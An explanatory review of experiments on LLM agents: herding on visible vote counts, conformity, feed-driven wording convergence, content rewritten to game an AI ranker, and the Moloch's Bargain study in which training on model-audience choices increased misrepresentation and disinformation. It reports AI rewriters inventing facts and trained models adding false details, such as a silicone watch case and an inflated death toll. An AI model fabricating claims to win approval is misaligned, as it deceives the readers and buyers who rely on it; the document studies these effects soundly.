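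Seeing earlier votes increased inequality between songs less for reasoning models than for people. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share and approaches 1 when one song takes everything. Sorting the songs and showing counts raised it by 0.31 for people, 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.44 for non-reasoning models. But the models' independent choices were already much more concentrated than people's (a Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.19), so their coefficient had less room to rise.

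### The first 30 voters

Hashemi and colleagues then asked how well the first 30 voters in a world, about 4% of the total, predicted the votes of everyone after them. This table compares that correlation with the correlation between a song's popularity and its intrinsic appeal:

| Voters | Counts shown: intrinsic appeal | Counts shown: first 30 voters | Sorted: intrinsic appeal | Sorted: first 30 voters |
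|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.349 | 0.925 | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average of 8 non-reasoning models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

For Gemma 3 4B in the sorted condition, the first 30 agents' votes almost completely determined the outcome, and the model's independent preferences had very little effect. When vote counts were shown but the songs were not sorted, GPT-5 was the only model whose later votes followed intrinsic appeal more closely than the first 30 voters' choices. People's later votes also followed intrinsic appeal more closely, by a wide margin.

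A high figure for the first 30 voters doesn't prove herding by itself. If a model has strong preferences, the votes of 30 copies would predict those of the next 690 fairly well even if no copy could see a count. The gap between the two correlations is better evidence, because it shows later agents following their own world's early votes where those votes departed from the model's usual taste. In the sorted condition, the gap averaged 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for the others.

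### Why early mistakes lasted

In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, later downloads matched intrinsic appeal better than earlier ones. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts shown and from 0.58 to 0.66 with songs sorted. Some of the model worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change with songs sorted was close to zero.

This matters less for GPT-5, whose choices never moved far from its own preferences, than for Gemma 3 4B, which had much more to correct. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that correction might also come after the 720th agent.

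The limit of four songs probably makes early mistakes harder to correct, because agents don't read the songs they pass over. When the researchers let agents choose 12 titles, the average divergence in the sorted condition fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for every model. Unpredictability fell only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.0 points. When the researchers made the non-reasoning models' word choices less random, those models' average divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

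Herding makes it hard to tell drift from selection, in the Price equation's sense of those terms. If later agents vote for a song because it is already ahead, a few lucky early votes give it a lasting advantage that looks just like a preference. Running eight worlds helps separate the two, because luck should favour different songs in different worlds. If songs with padded lyrics win in all eight, the voters probably share a taste for padding. An observer can't make this comparison on a live forum, which has only one history.

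### Do stronger models herd less?

Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's herding with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other tasks. Models with higher scores tended to herd less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 when songs were sorted and −0.55 when only counts were shown. The second correlation was not quite statistically significant.

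Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of general ability from that of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which doesn't, have similar ability scores of 19 and 21. In the sorted condition, R1's votes had a correlation of 0.63 with its independent choices, compared with 0.32 for V3.1, which suggests that reasoning has a separate benefit. But GPT-5 nano also reasons and scores 19, and its correlation was only 0.39.

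The experiment did not include the newest models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so it can't show whether the trend continues. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding to decline on simple tasks like this one as models improve, but they warn that harder tasks, discussion between agents and rewards for agreement could increase it.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) used a different sort of test and found no advantage for stronger models. Eight models followed a norm stated in the prompt 80% to 88% of the time, and the correlation between capability and conformity was only 0.07. Whether the norm was an executive's order or something a few people had mentioned casually made no significant difference. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model may reasonably treat a stated norm as an instruction, which a vote count is not.

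### How fair is the comparison with people?

The nine-to-one ratio may not hold for models and people in general, because the people listened to the songs while the agents read lyrics. Someone who has heard a song usually has a definite reaction to it, but a model may form only a weak opinion from 154 words of lyrics. A voter with a weak opinion has good reason to give more weight to others' votes.

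The question also differed, because people decided whether to download a song for themselves, while agents were prompted to say whether they would recommend it to others. The number of earlier recommendations is relevant to that question, so some of what was counted as herding could be a sensible answer. Asking agents "do you like this song?" instead would help settle this.

The agents in each population were also copies of one model. Later visitors to the Music Lab could bring tastes that the early visitors lacked, which may be how the human worlds corrected themselves. Copies of one model are less likely to add new tastes, even with different personas. A mixture of models might correct itself better, but the experiment didn't include one.

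Smaller differences include the layout and the number of songs each voter tried. The first Music Lab experiment showed songs in a grid, while the agents saw a list. Each agent tried four songs, while people could try as many as they liked, but people averaged 3.8 and 3.6 in the two Music Lab experiments, so this difference probably didn't matter much. People also tend to choose from the top of a sorted list, which adds to their apparent herding, so the comparison may understate how much more the models respond to the counts themselves.

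Hashemi and colleagues call the human data a qualitative benchmark and say someone should repeat their exact experiment with people. Until then, the comparisons between models are much more reliable than those between models and humans.

Models also can't stand in for people in such a test. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had eight models act out 30 classic social experiments. GPT-6-Luna predicted the direction of the human result 81% of the time when asked directly, but its behaviour matched that direction only 53% of the time when it played the participants. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 87% and 59%. Across all eight models, experiments on networks and communication went in the wrong direction almost as often as the right one.

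### Other experiments with visible votes

Language models seem to be most influenced by their peers when a decision is close. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models for the conformity Solomon Asch studied in the 1950s, when he found that people often agreed with a group that was obviously wrong. All the frontier models tested conformed when the group's answer was close to their own, but they hardly moved towards an answer far from it. Ten peers often had no more effect than five. On a forum, herding would therefore be most likely among posts of similar appeal, where a few early votes could decide the order.

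Agents sometimes largely ignore the counts they see. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trading simulation in which agents saw how many others followed each trading style. Only Qwen agents showed a significant tendency to herd. Agents running on GPT-4o mini, Gemini and DeepSeek did not, even when they had a predisposition to do so, although GPT-4o mini was among the models that herded most in the song experiment. The traders could also see how well each style had performed, and perhaps a model relies less on the crowd when it has better evidence.

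In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) placed 558 agents running on a small Qwen model in a simulated version of the Chinese network Weibo, with live counts of likes and reshares. Each one-unit rise in popularity, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of a response by about 102 in feeds of about 7 posts and by about 45 in feeds of about 33. But when the prompt described reposting as typical behaviour, popularity had more effect in larger feeds.

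These multipliers exaggerate herding, because an attractive post would have collected more early likes and more later responses even if no agent had looked at its count. Every agent in the simulation could see the counts, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown. The song experiment included an independent world to solve this problem.

*The PIMMUR Principles*, a 2025 audit, raises the broader objection that many herding tests show a model a fixed tally of invented votes. The model interacts with nobody, and it may recognise a famous experiment and adjust its behaviour to fit the expected result. After replacing the tally with a round-table discussion, the researchers concluded that earlier reports of herding were probably an artefact of the test.

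The song experiment answers half of this, because its counts came from real earlier choices, though a model might still recognise the Music Lab. But many forums show agents a tally, so a strong reaction to tallies is the relevant behaviour there, even if the same model would resist the crowd in conversation.

### When a majority outlasts its cause

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how a model weighs the majority against its own leaning. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Agents took turns to see what everyone else supported and then picked a side. One formula fitted nearly all the results:

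chance of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. When 90% of the group supports B, it chooses A only 6% of the time. A large group that starts there will settle with about 96% supporting B, although every agent leans towards A. With a stronger leaning or weaker conformity, the group would shift to A. De Marzo and colleagues found that 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT fell in the range where a group can stay with the opinion its members lean against.

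They also added agents that never changed their minds and later removed them. With 50 ordinary agents running on Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn ones were enough to reverse the majority on one question about gender. The majority stayed reversed after the stubborn agents were removed, even though the ordinary agents, unlike most forum voters, could keep revising their choices. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

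### Designing a vote that resists herding

The most direct remedy is to hide the counts while agents vote. The song experiment tested this with its independent world, and the results from that world's two halves matched each other far more closely than the results from the influence worlds did. But hiding the counts doesn't change what the voters like. If every model prefers padded posts, the forum will rank padded posts first more reliably than it did with visible counts.

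A forum could also wait to show vote counts until a post or a group of posts has enough votes. Neither Hashemi and colleagues nor the other researchers here tested a delay, but the results from the independent world suggest roughly how long it should last. Random groups of 720 agents differed by 0.28 points per song. Chance differences shrink roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so groups of 180 would differ by about 0.6 points and groups of 30 by about 1.4, which is two-thirds of an average song's share. To rank 48 similar items, a delay would therefore need to cover hundreds of voters. Few forum posts get that many votes, so on most forums, permanently hiding the counts from agents that can vote would make more sense.

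Even with vote counts hidden, earlier votes can still influence later ones if the feed puts the most upvoted posts first. The models in the song experiment could see all 48 titles, and position had little effect on their choices, but an agent that loads only the first page of a forum can't vote for posts on later pages. The forum could show some posts in random order, or send new posts to a random sample of agents before ranking them. Divergence dropped when agents read 12 songs, which suggests that having each agent read more posts before voting would also help.

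If a site does show votes, the format matters. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running on a small Mistral model how many of the accounts they followed had shared a post, then asked whether they would share it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The number of accounts an agent followed also mattered. An agent following 20 accounts became more likely than not to share after about 6 or 7 of them had, while an agent following 152 needed about 12 to 18. Displaying "20 votes" or "20% of readers" could therefore produce different amounts of herding, and a designer should test both with the models that will be voting.

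Voters' names may be worth hiding too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when their own votes were public. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) links conformity to the identity of the peers whose answers a model sees, so an agent might follow some voters more readily than others if it knew who they were. A secret ballot avoids both problems but makes it harder for outsiders to spot fake accounts.

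Telling agents to ignore the crowd is a less attractive fix. According to Hashemi and colleagues, Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found that methods for resisting wrong peers generally also made models less willing to learn from correct ones. Hiding the counts until voting ends avoids most of this trade-off, because agents can still use the final ranking to decide what to read.

Deleting fake votes may not undo their effects. If later agents voted for a post because of its fake lead, their votes are real and will remain after a moderator removes the fake ones. De Marzo and colleagues' stubborn agents had a similar lasting effect. A more thorough repair would be to discard all votes cast after the manipulation began, then show the affected posts to new voters without vote counts.

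## Writing that adapts to model rankings: two simulations

In the song experiment, votes affected only the popularity of a fixed set of songs. Agents on a forum also write posts, often just after reading ones that have won votes. Two simulations from August 2026 include this writing step. In the first, agents post after reading a feed ranked by other agents' likes. In the second, a model rewrites web pages to resemble those that another model ranks highly.

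### A feed ranked by agents' likes

Usman and Williamson (2026) built a small simulated social network called PV-SST (Peer-Voted Social Simulation Testbed) for *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. In each trial, 12 agents with assigned personas argued about a platform policy question, such as whether sites should label AI-made content. Six agents started in favour and six against. In each of six rounds, every agent wrote a post of at most 180 characters, updated its stance, and then voted on up to five other posts (like, ignore or downvote).

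The agents ran on seven small open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. Each model ran on every combination of four topics, four random seeds and four conditions, for a total of 448 trials. In the control condition, agents saw only the topic. From the second round on, agents in the feed condition also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. The other two conditions added hostile accounts to the feed.

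Usman and Williamson compared the wording of the 12 final posts in each trial, using a similarity score that gives more weight to words that few of the posts contain. The score ranges from 0 for two posts with no words in common to 1 for two with the same words in the same proportions. The feed raised the average score by 0.0082 for the four smaller models (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and by 0.0109 for the three larger ones (0.0069 to 0.0151). The score rose on all four topics in both groups, and for every model except Gemma 4 E4B.

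The effect is reliable but very small. Suppose every post has 20 different words of equal weight. Each word that two posts share adds 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 to their score, so a rise of 0.01 means one extra shared word for every five pairs of posts.

Similar wording also doesn't mean similar opinions, since a reply that attacks a post will reuse many of its words. Usman and Williamson ran into this problem in an earlier pilot on misinformation, where one automatic measure of meaning failed to distinguish rebuttals from endorsements. When they asked two LLM judges to label the agents' stances instead, the judges agreed on only 43.6% of the labels.

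The evidence on opinions in the main experiment is weaker. For each trial, the researchers picked one of the two sides and measured the share of its six agents who were still on it at the end. With the smaller models, the feed reduced this share by 3.9 percentage points, or 15 agents out of 384, and 12 of those 15 ran on Qwen 3.5 4B. With the larger models, the reduction was 1.0 point, or 3 agents out of 288, which could easily be chance. Usman and Williamson describe this as suppression of minority views, although the two sides started equal in size.

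In the study's main test, each agent saw one hostile post per round, whether one account or four were pushing the argument. Under that condition, four accounts did not reliably sway agents more than one did. A real campaign could still use its extra accounts to vote its posts up the feed, which this test did not allow.

### Exposure or ranking?

PV-SST's feed condition differs from the control in two ways: agents read one another's posts, and likes rank those posts. The main result doesn't show that votes made the posts more alike, because an agent that reads any five posts about political advertising will probably pick up some of their words, even if nobody has voted on them.

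Usman and Williamson acknowledge this and propose adding a condition in which agents see their peers' posts without rankings. Suppose the average similarity were 0.100 when agents saw only the topic, 0.108 with an unranked feed and 0.110 with a ranked one. Exposure to the posts would then account for 0.008 of the rise and ranking for 0.002. The experiment measured similarity only for the topic alone and the ranked feed.

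One extra condition might not be quite enough, because a feed of the most-liked posts also shows nearly everyone the same posts. If the unranked feed gave each agent its own random selection, the ranked feed could produce more similar wording just because its readers had more reading in common. A fuller design would look like this:

| Condition | Agents see peers' posts | All see the same posts | Likes choose the posts |
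|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | No | No | No |
| Separate random feeds | Yes | No | No |
| One shared random feed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most-liked posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the last two rows would be the effect of the votes. Post order also complicates the comparison. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 70% of the simulated agents' engagement went to the first three posts in the feed. An agent reads the whole feed as one prompt, so high-ranked posts come early in it, and models tend to treat early text differently. Randomizing the order of posts in every condition would remove the advantage of appearing early.

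### Content written to be picked by AI search

The agents in PV-SST wrote after reading a feed but had nothing to gain from likes, whereas website owners often benefit when a model chooses their content. Answer engines such as ChatGPT's search retrieve web pages, pass a few of them to a language model, and return a written answer with links. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or rewriting content so that these engines select it. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), GEO consultants most often advise publishers to add question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, author information and structured data, which labels a page's contents for machines.

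Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, point out that commercial GEO does more than most academic studies test. Companies track how often live answer engines mention a client, then place posts on sites that the engines often cite, such as Reddit. Academic studies mostly assume the engine has already retrieved the page and test only whether a rewrite improves its position in the answer.

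Rewriting may not achieve much on its own. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods such as a more authoritative tone, added statistics and rarer words on documents from six domains, and found most of them largely ineffective. A document's position in the list given to the model mattered far more. Gains also shrank as more documents used the same method, which is expected because a document can move up only if another moves down.

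### The CHASE cycle

These tests cover a single round of rewriting. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, took documents from the same six domains and let them adapt to a model's rankings for 20 rounds. They used 20 queries per domain, each with 5 to 10 documents, and repeated the simulation with five random seeds. Each round has up to four steps:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite puts the documents for each query in order, from most to least recommended or helpful. It does this five times with the documents shuffled, and each document gets its average rank.
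2. **Find the winners' features.** A program measures 25 features of every document, such as word count, headings, statistics and similarity to the query. It labels the top 10% of documents as winners and fits a logistic regression, which estimates a document's chance of winning from its features. The five features with the largest weights become targets, and the winners' average on each feature is the value to aim for.
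3. **Rewrite.** Winners stay as they are. Every other document has a 2 in 7 chance of a rewrite by GPT-5.4-mini, which gets the five targets and an instruction to preserve the facts. The program rejects a rewrite if its length differs from the original's by more than 50%.
4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The average of the three is its quality score.

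The ranker, rewriter and judge come from three different companies, so self-preference shouldn't affect the results much.

In CHASE, no document disappears or gains extra copies. If each new version descends only from the version before it, every document has exactly one descendant, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and all of the change appears as transmission. The rankings still cause part of that change, because they determine the direction of the rewriting. Separating that part requires a control with the same rewriting and different targets.

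Gao and colleagues also checked whether an answer engine would cite the high-ranked documents. When Gemini wrote answers from the same documents, a cited document outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time. This supports using rank as a substitute for visibility, although the same model did both the ranking and the citing.

### A weaker link between the target and quality

CHASE's main measure, ρ, is the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the current targets and its quality score. At 0, closeness to the targets would be unrelated to quality. These are the results, averaged over the five seeds:

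| Domain | ρ, start | ρ, round 20 | Quality, start | Quality, round 20 | Similarity of texts, start | Similarity of texts, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 0.731 | 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 | 0.334 | 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 | 0.406 | 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 | 0.513 | 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.517 | 0.524 |
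| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.626 | 0.628 |

The link between the targets and quality weakened in all six domains, with the average ρ falling from 0.122 to 0.054. Even at the start, the targets were a poor guide to quality.

About four-fifths of the average fall in ρ came in the first five rounds, with no clear trend after round 10. ρ also fluctuated a lot within individual domains. In News, it was 0.191 at round 15, higher than at the start, and then dropped to 0.060. All six domains ended lower than they started, which would happen only once in 64 times if each were equally likely to rise or fall. This is fairly good evidence of a real decline, although at round 15 only five of the six had fallen.

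Average quality did not generally fall. It rose in Retail, barely changed in News and Debate, and fell by 0.04 in Video games and 0.08 in Web. It fell most clearly in Books, dropping at every check, by 0.18 in total. Yet ρ fell least in Books, and it fell by almost half in Retail, where quality rose. A weaker link to quality therefore does not mean that the documents are getting worse.

It also does not prove that the rankings got worse. The measure ρ uses closeness to five targets, not rank, and Gemini may have recognised good documents by something outside the 25 features. Gao and colleagues examined the answers that Gemini wrote from the documents. The answers changed little in most domains, but those to web questions covered about 15 percentage points less of a checklist of what a complete answer should include.

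### What the controls rule out

Perhaps any repeated rewriting would weaken the link. To test this, Gao and colleagues ran a control in three domains, with three seeds each, in which the same model rewrote documents towards randomly chosen targets:

| Domain | ρ with targets from the ranking | ρ with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.096 → 0.097 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.221 → 0.185 |
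| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.009 → 0.023 |

The link weakened more with real targets in all three domains, and Gao and colleagues conclude that adapting to the ranking is associated with the decline. The News and Retail results support this conclusion, but Debate adds little support because its control started near zero and finished below the main simulation.

The starting values of ρ suggest that the results are noisy. Before any documents had been rewritten, ρ was 0.104 in the main Debate simulation and 0.050 in a version that differed only in how it chose which documents to rewrite. That gap is nearly as large as the fall of 0.065 that the main simulation found in Debate. One likely reason is that each domain has only about 10 to 20 winners per round, so chance strongly influences which five of the 25 features become targets.

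In a second control, the ranking continued but nobody rewrote the documents, so the similarity of the texts necessarily stayed the same. The change in ρ would have been more useful, since it would show how much ρ moves when only the rankings and targets vary.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This idea is now called Goodhart's law and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

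CHASE is a mild example. Suppose there are ten web pages, five good and five poor. Four of the good pages and one of the poor ones have clear headings, so a page with headings is good 80% of the time, and a ranker could reasonably favour headings. The owners of the other five pages notice and add headings too, so a page with headings is now good only 50% of the time. No page has got worse, but headings no longer help anyone find the good ones.

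Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing the thing that it used to indicate.
- Adversarial: other people or agents, with their own goals, exploit the measure.

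The headings are a causal case of Goodhart's law, and also an adversarial one if the owners add them to get visitors. The regressional kind can occur even if nobody rewrites anything. Suppose a text's score is its quality plus an unrelated bonus for style, both follow a bell curve, and quality has twice the variance of the bonus. A formula in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then implies that when texts have extremely high scores, about two-thirds of their lead comes from quality and one-third from style. Within that top group, the correlation between score and quality approaches zero, but the texts are still very good.

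Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because stronger selection keeps improving quality, even though the score becomes uninformative. In the weak form of the law, quality stays below its maximum no matter how strong the selection is, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. In their example of the strong form, extreme values are much more likely for the error than for quality. Most of CHASE's domains lie between the benign and strong cases, with a weaker link between score and quality and roughly constant quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions concern the limit of ever stronger selection, so we can't tell from 20 rounds which one applies.

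Rewriting website profiles can leave users worse off even if the underlying documents don't change. In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which a user's agent reads short profiles of 100 websites to decide which to consult. Ten per cent of the sites had agents that could rewrite their profiles, but the documents behind the profiles stayed fixed. Over 60 days of activity, the rewriting sites gained 48.6% more exposure, while the quality of the user agent's choices fell by 1.25 points.

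### Did the texts become more alike?

The simulation found very little homogenization, which is what the "H" in CHASE stands for. The similarity of documents about the same query rose by at most 0.014, in Video games, and fell by 0.011 in Retail.

Other simulations have found much more copying. In *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), groups of four or five small language models competed for the top place in a search ranking over 30 rounds. Conventional search functions, not LLM judges, ranked the documents. The winning documents grew steadily more similar to earlier winners, and in groups of five Gemma agents, about 2.5 of the five documents were still distinct by the end. People copied one another less in a comparable seven-round contest. Human quality ratings of the models' documents fell only marginally.

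*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) calls this strategy "mimicking the winner" and reports it in contests among people, among models, and between people and models. CHASE may have avoided it because its rewriter never saw a winning document, only a list of targets, such as a number of paragraphs, and an instruction to keep the original facts. An agent on a forum is much more like Mordo and colleagues' agents, because it can read the posts that won.

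CHASE's similarity measure could also miss similarities that a reader would notice. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mainly represent what a text is about. If descriptions of two different kettles both gained the same headings, bullet points and bold type, their embeddings might barely move closer together.

When Mordo and colleagues told agents not to copy, more documents stayed distinct, but quality and relevance were lower in most rounds, perhaps because the top documents were worth learning from. A search engine can instead reward variety in its results. Madmon and Kurland (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, note that this reduces copying, but that with existing methods the writers may never settle on stable documents. They propose ranking functions that guarantee the writers will.

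### A fixed ranker, short-sighted writers and a model as judge

CHASE's ranker stays the same for all 20 rounds. A real search company would probably change its ranker if headings stopped being informative, and a developer might retrain the ranker on the new documents. A forum's voters can also change in response to what they read, including the vote counts. The simulation can't show whether the link would recover after such a change or whether writers would move on to another feature.

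Changing the ranking rule can help, at least in simulation. Guo and colleagues had their platform use each site's record. The platform showed the user's agent relevant documents from the site that had been cited in earlier answers, and it withheld some opportunities from sites that had rewritten their profiles but repeatedly failed to be cited. The quality of choices rose above what it had been before any profiles were rewritten, and the share of unsupported claims in profiles fell by 43.8%. On a forum, the equivalent might be a record of whether an author's earlier bug fixes had worked.

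The writers in CHASE respond to the current winners without planning ahead or considering what their competitors will do. They also get a statistical analysis of every document in the competition, which real publishers don't, so adaptation may look faster in CHASE than it would be in practice. The website agents in Guo and colleagues' market saw only their own records, yet they still reached a harmful state, and their profiles hardly changed over the last 20 days. So the harm doesn't depend on perfect information.

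The judge is another language model, and it may share some of the ranker's preferences even though a different company made it. Three people rated 60 of the documents to check its scores. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the judge's and supported the finding from its scores that quality changed less than ρ did. That is reasonable agreement for a whole set of documents, but 60 documents spread over six domains are far too few to confirm a change of 0.04 or 0.08 in any one domain. The published 95% interval for the correlation, 0.49 to 0.66, is also narrower than 60 independent documents would give (roughly 0.38 to 0.73).

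Invented facts were harder for the judge to catch because it saw only the query and the document. The rewriter's instructions included a general ban on invention, but they also encouraged it to some extent, because some targets called for expert quotations or references to studies. Gao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit 3,472 rewrites, and it found fabrication in 3.4%. They think errors are unlikely to have built up over time, because later rewrites passed the audit at least as often as early ones.

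But the audit compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so a false claim added in round 3 would count as part of the original in round 4. A document that never wins is rewritten an average of 5.7 times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite has a 3.4% chance of adding a false claim, about 18% of such documents would contain at least one by the end. An invented statistic could also raise a document's score for completeness.

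## Training models on what a model audience chose

The agents in PV-SST and the rewriter in CHASE adapted to votes, but their underlying models stayed the same. Training a model on the winning texts changes the model itself.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on what an audience of language models chose. They wanted to know whether competing for an audience makes models less honest. The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

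### Pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The prompts contained the product listing, biography or article, and told the model to stay faithful to it. For each of 1,024 items per task, the model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated readers each chose one. GPT-4o-mini played every reader, using short character biographies. (One of the shoppers was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

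They compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the text that lost the majority vote and trained the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The second method, text feedback, did the same but also trained the model to predict what each reader had written about the two texts. Both methods went through the data once, so this is a single round of selection.

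The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on 1,024 new items, where a win rate of 50% would mean no gain. GPT-4o checked the texts for problems, using one fixed question for each. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Wins against untrained version | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
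| Elections | Wins against untrained version | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Wins against untrained version | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The study's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning gave Llama the 6.3-point lead over an even split and raised misrepresentation by 5.7% of its earlier rate. Text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, from about 23 flagged pitches out of 1,024 to about 27. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.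 Only the social media figures all come from one model and method, Qwen with text feedback, where disinformation rose 188.6%, from about 17 flagged posts to about 49.

Disinformation also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked only whether the text introduced a number that the source didn't explicitly contain. This check misses false statements without numbers, and it could flag a correct percentage calculated from the source's figures. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples for four of the five questions, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. That is good agreement, but 20 examples are too few to rule out one false alarm per hundred texts, which would matter a lot because GPT-4o flags only about two per hundred.

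A second version of the experiment gives a better idea of how much the rates vary by chance. Its readers were described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The untrained models hadn't learned from either audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both versions. Yet untrained Llama added numbers to 7.8% of its posts in the first version and 5.9% in the second, so a two-point change in one cell of the table could be chance.

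Misrepresentation and populist language still rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. This consistency is more convincing than any single figure, even though some of the comparisons share a baseline. Changes in the other problems depended on the audience. With the second set of readers, disinformation in speeches did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, although the trained models won by larger margins in all three tasks.

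El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Across 49 products, participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate among simulated shoppers. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although 19 people judged each pair. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.1, the 925 choices would carry as much information as about 330 independent ones. The preference would probably still be statistically significant, but the close match with the simulation is partly due to chance.

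### Did the audience reward falsehood?

One of El and Zou's examples is a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description doesn't say.

The simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches, not the description, so they couldn't tell that the model had invented the silicone. They could reward it for being a concrete detail, but not for being false. The same holds for a post about a bombing in Quetta, in which the trained model gave the death toll as 80 instead of the article's "at least 78", since nobody is likely to prefer 80 to 78.

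A lie can still have an advantage, because an honest writer can offer only what is true. If a battery lasts a day, an honest writer can't promise a week. An audience that votes for the week-long battery would be rewarding an attractive claim that only a dishonest writer can make, but the votes alone would look the same if the audience preferred lies.

Llama's social media posts suggest that false numbers, at least, were not necessary for winning, because its trained versions beat the untrained one while adding fewer numbers of their own. A more direct test, which El and Zou don't report, would compare how often winners and losers contained false claims in the pairs that the readers voted on. If 3% of winners and 2% of losers did, training on the winners would raise the rate in the data from 2.5% to 3%. If the rates were equal, the votes could not explain a rise in falsehood, and the cause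 would have to be the training itself.

The best evidence on the question comes from human audiences. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about politics with 76,977 people in the UK. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points of opinion change. But models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

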